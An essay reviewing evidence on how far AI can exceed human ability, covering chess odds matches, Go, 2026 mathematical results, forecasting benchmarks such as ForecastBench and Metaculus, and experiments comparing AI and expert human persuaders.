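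François Chollet argued in 2017 that a mind's achievements depend on its body, its surroundings and the culture it learns from, so if only the mind improves, something else soon becomes the bottleneck. He pointed to science, where the number of researchers has grown enormously but progress, in his view, has stayed roughly steady.

Thinking can't replace all experiments, but it can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose one of 1,024 bottles is contaminated, a test takes a week, and a laboratory can run ten tests at once. Testing the bottles individually could take about two years. A cleverer experimenter would number them from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits, and for each digit test a mixture of samples from all the bottles with a 1 in that place. The ten results give the digits of the contaminated bottle's number, 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one, so the search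 takes one week.

No amount of extra intelligence would get the answer from these tests in less than a week. Ten yes-or-no results are also the fewest that can always distinguish 1,024 possibilities. So the objection implies that each problem takes some minimum amount of time and testing, but that minimum may be far less than people currently need. The objection would become a prediction if someone named a discovery and the least time it could take.

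The AI Futures Project makes a similar reply about learning from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because safety limited how fast they could learn on real roads. The group answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so a lack of experience on real roads can't be what held the cars back. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners steer correctly without understanding how they do it, which suggests that they are reusing abilities that evolution had already built and that the twenty hours leave out most of the training.

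Limits on experiments that involve people are harder to get around. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies will not let AI developers rapidly scale up trials of drugs or economic policies, and they think societies shouldn't. An AI that learns more efficiently would need fewer such trials, but it would still need permission to run them.

### Two predictions that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than most sceptics by predicting AI's limits on specific tasks. They accept that AI far outperforms people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real work. They argue that in many other areas irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same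 prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

High irreducible error shrinks the advantage of a perfect reasoner. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% every time and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% every time does only slightly worse, averaging 0.22.

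But the amount of irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better information would show that two-thirds of those events really had a 95% chance and the rest had 20%. A forecaster with that information would average about 0.085. So events can look very random to everyone now, and an AI that reads far more than any team could might still predict them much better. For their prediction to hold, that extra reading must add little to what good human forecasters already know.

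The AI Futures Project replies that sceptics would have misjudged the limit of forecasting ability at every earlier date. In 1980 they might have set it at the level of professional pundits. Philip Tetlock's research then identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy, and later methods for combining many forecasts did better still. This history is a good reason not to assume that today's best teams have reached the limit, but it can't show that they haven't. The group itself calls forecasting a well-chosen example and expects little further improvement to be possible.

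On persuasion, the group notes that someone who had never left their village could hardly have imagined Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. The prediction is harder to test here, because fraud victims usually believe at the time that they are serving their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. If an AI persuaded someone only because it never got tired, they would have to decide whether that counted.

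Even so, these predictions are the clearest tests either side has offered. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, describes them as already false or soon to be false. Researchers have since compared AI with skilled people at both tasks.

### Amodei's middle position

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world almost at once and the idea that it would add very little. He thinks the returns depend on what else a task needs, and lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

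- The outside world has its own pace. Cells divide and materials wear out at a certain speed, whoever is watching.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but they need accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People set limits through laws and habits, and through their reluctance to change.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, allow no exceptions.

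Amodei's most useful point is that some of these limits loosen over time. An AI might develop a cell test that replaces some mouse experiments. It could also design better instruments to collect missing data, or help reform clinical trials.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with eight years of thinking and two of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would do the thinking in about a month, but the project would still take a little over two years, and even infinitely fast thinking would not bring it below two. If the AI also found a way to halve the waiting, the project would take about 13 months. Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains have to come from shortening the wait.

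This makes Amodei's position more realistic than either extreme, but also easier to defend after the fact, since he could attribute almost any disappointment to one of the five factors. His timetable for curing diseases avoids this problem because it gives dates. The framework also implies that AI should advance soonest in fields with few outside delays. AI's recent successes in mathematics fit this, but people who expect much less from AI could explain them just as easily by pointing out that mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory.

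Experimental science would provide a better test. Zhang reports that some research teams are developing systems in which AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out. If Amodei is right, such systems should need fewer experiments and less waiting for each discovery as the AI improves. If Kelly is right, making the AI smarter should soon make little difference.

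## Measured room above human ability in games and mathematics

Games and mathematics give the most exact measurements of how far AI has surpassed people. A game has a winner, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so neither result depends on an expert's opinion.

### Elo ratings and the chess ceiling

Chess players measure strength with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

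E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2882, while engine ranking lists put the best programs above 3600. Engines earn those ratings by playing each other, so the two scales don't match exactly. If the true gap were 700 points, Carlsen at his peak would score, on average, fewer than two points in 100 games.

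The best engines mostly draw with each other from the normal starting position. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship therefore choose openings that favour one side, and each engine plays both sides. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) records that 47 of the 100 games in one recent final still ended in draws. Stockfish won 35 games and Leela Chess Zero won 18, a lead of only about 60 Elo points.

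Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then in chess, as in noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. The best humans play far below that limit, and engines seem to have closed most of the gap.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

An engine can still show extra skill by starting at a disadvantage. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. A grandmaster who loses a knight for nothing will usually resign.

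Volunteers have trained special versions of Leela for these games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that playing the best moves matters much less in them than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to give up more pawns to do so. The aim is to make the position so complicated that the human player eventually makes a mistake.

The results below come from the Leela Chess Zero project's own reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from forum posts by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project. His posts *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describe Hikaru Nakamura's matches. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) covers the remaining two results. "3 min + 2 s" means each player has three minutes for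 the whole game, plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Points, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Knight | Classical (slow) | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 22–9 |
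| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 14–20 |
| Queen | 1 min | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess | 363–83 |

The Elo formula can also estimate a rating from a score. Leela scored 81% in the one-minute games without its queen, which corresponds to a lead of 256 points. Its opponents averaged about 3100 on the website's scale for such games, so Leela was playing at about 3350, roughly the highest rating any person had on that scale.

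People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six games and drew four against Leela at knight odds, with three minutes plus two seconds per move. He won one and drew three of the match's four slower games. Leela's rook-odds results correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz (fast chess) and 2321 when its opponents had 90 minutes. Leela played at blitz speed in both, so the extra time was worth about 600 points to its opponents.

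The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine, Leela, is an even match for a player rated about 2400 when Leela starts without a rook, and about 2600 when it starts without a knight. A 2600 player is a strong grandmaster, so a handful of elite players should still win a slow match if Leela starts without a knight.

The most recent large test was the queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026, which offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25–32.

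Online results probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who start winning move on to a harder handicap, while those who are losing keep trying. Leela also moves quickly, which tempts people to do the same. The Jerusalem tournament avoided much of these problems by offering prize money and letting people play on real boards. Lichess uses a strong engine to grade each player's accuracy, and nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%.

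These results directly measure how much disadvantage skill can overcome, but only against opponents who make mistakes. An engine that starts without a knight would almost certainly lose every game against perfect play. A person defending a large advantage therefore benefits a lot from having time to think and from simplifying the position, which leaves fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Go, and superhuman play with holes

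AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. The result showed that there was room above human ability in Go, but gave little idea of how much. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. After 40 days, its Elo rating was 5185, against 3739 for the older version, which would be expected to win about one game in 4,000 at that difference.

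Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before. Some of the gain may come from memorising openings that programs recommend. Still, professionals had not reached the limit of human ability, even in a game that people had studied for centuries.

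Superhuman programs can also have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then surround and capture the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

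KataGo's developers have since added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others. Each stopped some known attacks, but a newly trained attacker could still beat every defended program in most games.

Leela has a similar problem. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess player describes beating the knight-odds version with an old opening line. An average score against ordinary opponents can't reveal such weaknesses, because those opponents rarely look for them. The weaknesses matter most where someone has a reason to look for them, as in computer security, and less in problems without an opponent, such as protein design.

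### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, where there is no opponent to beat, an AI can show that there is room above human ability by solving problems that people have long failed to solve.

The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that the company's AI, Claude, had found with Alpöge guiding the approach (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line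 version with separate computer checks.

In December an Anthropic model also settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. In ordinary three-dimensional space, every such rule maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the origin alone or the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the five-page paper in which the model constructed an operator with no such subspace.

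Benchmarks show how quickly this ability arrived. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult math problems from Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Mathematicians already knew the answers to these problems, so a high score shows that AI has caught up with experts across many fields, but not that it has passed them. With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer measure progress. Open problems are better evidence of room above human ability, but AI's record on them looks stronger than it is because failed attempts usually don't make news, and some problems, such as P versus NP, remain unsolved.

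AI has also shown that people misjudged where some limits lay. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He expected the maximum to grow only very slightly faster than n. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. As n increases, the ratio of this number to the one Erdős expected grows without limit.

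### Matrix multiplication and the exponent 9/4

Experts made the opposite mistake with matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including whenever they run an AI model. The school method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest exponent of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It must be at least 2 because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

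In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he had set out to prove that eight were necessary. The saving compounds because a large matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of smaller ones, which can be split again. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take ten rounds of splitting, Strassen's method needs 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, while the school method needs 8¹⁰, over a billion. In general, his method needs about n^2.81 multiplications for two n × n matrices.

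Later progress was extremely slow. A bound of about 2.3755 on the exponent dates from 1990. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the record from 2.37287 to 2.37286, and by 2024 it had reached 2.371339. Many researchers still expected the true value to be 2, but they knew that their main technique could not prove it. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, a web page that tracks the problem, even broad generalisations of the technique could not go below about 2.3078.

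OpenAI's models used a different starting point. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) dates a bound below 2.258 to late September 2026 and a bound of 9/4, or 2.25, to 2 October. In a few weeks, the bound fell about 29 times as far as it had between 1990 and 2024.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how the method works. It exploits the fact that polynomials are cheap to multiply:

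1. Multiplying a polynomial with 10 coefficients by one with 12 seems to take 120 multiplications. But the product has only 21 coefficients, so its values at 21 points determine it. A computer can evaluate both polynomials at 21 fixed points, multiply each pair of values, and work out the product from the results. That takes 21 multiplications, since multiplying by fixed numbers doesn't count towards the total.
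2. This one product can also do the work of three smaller ones. Two use the low and high ends of the longer polynomial, and a third fits in between. Done separately, the three would take 30 multiplications. The third fits only approximately, but the error can be made as small as anyone likes, which is enough for finding the exponent.
3. The three smaller products are tiny matrix multiplications that share a factor. Further steps separate them and combine many of them into large matrix products, and the saving grows with each repetition until the exponent approaches 9/4.

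OpenAI's proof did not give an explicit algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) did. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every number system in which division works, and showed that these ingredients could not lower it below 9/4. Like the earlier limit of 2.3078, that limit applied to only one method, and a new idea might have produced a lower bound.

On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can improve on the exponent of 9/4. The proof shows how an algorithm that beat 9/4 by a fixed margin could be used to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the process would eventually make the networks smaller than a proven minimum, so no such algorithm exists. For every n of at least 2, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications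 or divisions. The value of the exponent has a computer-checked proof in Lean.

Before the autumn, the best method's exponent was 0.371 above the expected answer of 2. In fact it could fall by only 0.121, about a third of that gap. That reduction, far larger than people had managed in three decades, has now been made. A superintelligence could find algorithms that are simpler or faster on real computers, but it could not lower the exponent further.

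Large room for improvement in a mathematical measure does not guarantee a large practical benefit. The exponent describes how the work grows for ever larger matrices and leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous. The practical effect is small so far, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

### What changes when checking is expensive

AI benefits both in training and in use when results are easy to check. In training, a program can play millions of games or attempt millions of problems and learn from the results without a person having to grade them. In use, it can make many attempts and keep only the one that passes.

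A model that finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000 has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts, and a perfect checker would identify it. If the checker instead wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 100, then out of 1,000 attempts it would accept about ten faulty proofs and one correct one. An accepted proof would have only a 9% chance of being right, making the same model far less useful.

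Even in mathematics, unchecked work is less reliable. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error. None of the three had been formalised. People still have to read the formal statement of a theorem, because a computer can check the proof but not whether the theorem is the one they wanted. For one set of results, noze counts twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages of argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published result was narrower than the company's first announcement.

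Medicine has no equivalent of the Lean proof checker. A new drug may look good in a computer model and in mice, then fail in people years later. An AI could still use these early tests to search through many candidates, but a hard enough search will also find drugs that pass only because the tests are flawed, much as KataGo's attackers found its blind spot. Better early tests would therefore make a more capable AI more useful, since without them much of its extra ability could go into finding drugs that pass the tests but fail in people.

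For this reason, the mathematics results are weaker evidence about other fields than they might seem, although they led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others, to expect superintelligence sooner. They show that experts can badly misjudge how much room for improvement is left, even in a subject they have studied for decades. That should lower confidence in claims that people are near the limit in other fields, and in claims that the limit must be far above human ability.

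Forecasting falls between mathematics and medicine. A question about an election eventually gets a clear answer, but that may take months, and nobody can rerun the election a million times to train a model.

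## Measured room above human ability in forecasting

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. The best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI at the time, but by the summer of 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up. This is consistent with the prediction, which rules out only a clear AI lead.

### How much of a score is chance

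The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, has one part that comes from chance and one that comes from the forecaster. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is irreducible error, and (f − p)² is the error the forecaster adds. In the earlier example of events with a 70% chance, the irreducible error is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% adds only 0.1² = 0.01, so over 95% of their score is due to chance.

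Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 50, and someone who is always certain and always right gets 100. But on events that each have a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster would get only about 54. The best achievable score depends on how random the events are, which can't be determined from the scores alone. An index of 69 could mean perfect forecasts of events that each had an 11% chance, or poor forecasts of events that were nearly certain.

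The best-known evidence that chance plays a large part in people's lives is the Fragile Families Challenge. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams used them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The researchers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

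The teams could train on only about 2,000 families, so a lack of data may explain part of the failure. In a 2024 follow-up, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and found that much of what shaped the outcomes either happened after the data ended or wasn't covered in the survey. More information can help with the second problem. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on Danish records covering about six million people, and it predicted early deaths better than earlier methods. Deaths may just be easier to predict than grades, so this doesn't show how much the scores in the American study would have risen with better records.

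### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks in a test called ForecastBench. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public statistics, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Models can't have memorised the answers, because the events haven't happened yet.

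The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters took part. Today's AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. It estimates the difficulty of a market question from how wrong the market was, and that of a dataset question from a statistical comparison of everyone's results, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

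In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, the best of them, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. There could still be a real difference in accuracy that the data were insufficient to detect.

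Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and give a machine less advantage from looking up many statistics. Four months earlier, Kučinskas and colleagues had extended the trend in a straight line and projected overall parity in May 2027.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by the autumn superforecasters had an index of 68.9 and the best AI had 68.8. Ordinary people had 62.8, and language models without special tuning had a little over 61. Index values can be compared only if they are from the same date. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench calculates the index relative to the difficulty of all its market questions, and newer questions had been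 harder.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects to how the comparison measures human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says the superforecasters had many questions and little time. About eight people forecast each question, while the company normally uses a team of at least 16.

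The company has an obvious interest, but the point about teams is good. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was especially about teams of trained people, which ForecastBench has not tested. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and it does not appear to have published results by early December.

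### Copying the market

On market questions, ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets AI systems see the market's forecast from ten days before the deadline. A market price combines the views of many people, so a system can score well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price.

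*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses more than 420,000 resolved forecasts to calculate the score of a forecaster that simply submits the market price given in the prompt. In August 2026, this copier would have earned an index of 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters, who had also seen market prices, and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no better than the copier.

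ForecastBench also runs its own standard models with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored higher, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse.

Dominus then tested 527 forecasters against the market individually. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt, so even a forecaster that copied the prompt's price exactly would tend to do worse than the market.

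Before the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) had the strongest evidence of beating the market. Dominus argues that neither result needs the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That seems reasonable. A system that copied the latest price would only have matched the market, so Cassi's lead, if real, came from something else, though that could have been combining several markets rather than reasoning about the events.

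General-purpose models look much weaker here. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much adding a model's forecast to the market price improves predictions. For standard models, the improvement was equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%, and it did not grow between GPT-3.5 and the models of early 2026. For the superforecasters of 2024, it was about 9%, enough to turn a forecast of 60% into one of 65%. That figure rests on one round with 56 market questions, and Vaticinus builds forecasting systems. Its data also contain weak evidence that systems with research tools do somewhat better, which would fit Cassi's results.

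The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market, and by its own account relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters did better. In September 2025, for instance, they were 100% sure of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. But when a cut happens, a 100% forecast improves on the Brier score of a 92% forecast by less than 0.01, while the penalty for a 100% forecast that turns out wrong is a full point. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so it would take a long time to tell skill from overconfidence this way.

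### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by giving people and AI bots the same questions in the same season and hiding the people's forecasts from the bots. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one and does the same for ten leading bots, which it picks by their results on other questions.

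A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the outcome that occurred a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 49% instead of 60%. The table combines results that Metaculus published in 2025, its spring 2026 report, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last interval is calculated from the p-value in Wilson's report.

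| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year, then nearly closed the gap with humans at some point between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer result looks even closer (p = 0.935), but it is weaker evidence of parity than the spring result because its wider interval is compatible with a lead of several points for either side.

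Individually, the professionals are still ahead of the bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Luck affects these individual rankings more than it affects the team scores. Combining the bots' forecasts helps only if the bots are good. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but describes the Cup as more like an exhibition match than a strict comparison.

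Rankings in an open contest can also make a bot look better than it is. A fairly simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### A ceiling or a crossing

Parity in 2026 fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and their critics', because AI would match people either if both had reached the ceiling or if AI were about to overtake them. The scores of the next year or so therefore matter more than the current ones.

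According to Kučinskas and colleagues, the best language models gained 2.4 index points on ForecastBench between October 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, AI would be two or three points ahead of the superforecasters by late 2027. If people are near the ceiling of forecasting ability, the gap should stay close to zero even as the same models keep improving at mathematics and programming. A lead of six points, as large as the superforecasters' lead over ordinary people, would clearly refute the prediction. If the lead were one point, both sides would probably argue about what "meaningfully" means.

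Metaculus is less precise. At current noise levels, the average of three more seasons would have a margin of error of two to four points. A small lead for the bots could easily go unnoticed, but another jump like the one before spring 2026 would be obvious.

A flat line would not by itself show that much better forecasts are impossible, though, because AI systems that rely on market prices could get stuck near the level of the human crowd. To rule this out, researchers would need to test them on questions that no market covers.

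Disagreement between equally good forecasters can show room for improvement even before AI outperforms humans. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would always give the same probability. So if two equally good forecasters disagree, neither is perfect, and the average of their forecasts will score better than either. Suppose one says 60% and the other 80% on an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, but a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain is also 0.01 if the event doesn't happen. At the superforecasters' current level on ForecastBench, a gain of 0.01 on every question would add about 1.7 index points.

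The Metaculus tournaments are well suited to this test because the professionals and the bots answer the same questions. Their forecasts evidently differed in the spring, when the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions but the bots often won by larger margins. The gain from combining their forecasts would depend on how far apart those forecasts usually were.

Averaging can show that there is some room above both teams, but not how much. To measure that, researchers would need to know the true chance of each event, which they can't find by rerunning history. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, play it on from the same point many times and count how often each outcome occurs. They can then compare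 a forecast with the actual probability instead of with a single outcome. Alexander expects real events to be harder to forecast than a game, so an AI whose forecasts were close to the best possible in *Freeciv* might still be far from that level in geopolitics.

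## Persuasion: what experiments show and what they leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks, forecasting and persuasion. The best AI systems have only matched trained people at forecasting, but in text conversations about politics they now clearly beat the best human persuaders that researchers have recruited. This lead is new. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found too little evidence to conclude that AI and people differed overall in persuasiveness.

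Most of these experiments follow the same pattern. A volunteer rates a statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), chats with a persuader by text, and then rates the statement again. Other volunteers, chosen at random, chat about something unrelated. The persuader's effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points might mean everybody moved by 10 points, or a tenth of the group moved by 100 and the rest did not move.

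### AI against champion debaters

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Three were about opinions on ten British policy proposals. Listeners did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI, and conversations lasted about 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

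The researchers sought out strong human opponents for the AI. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change people's minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers. Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, picking positions they expected to argue well, and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000.

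| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

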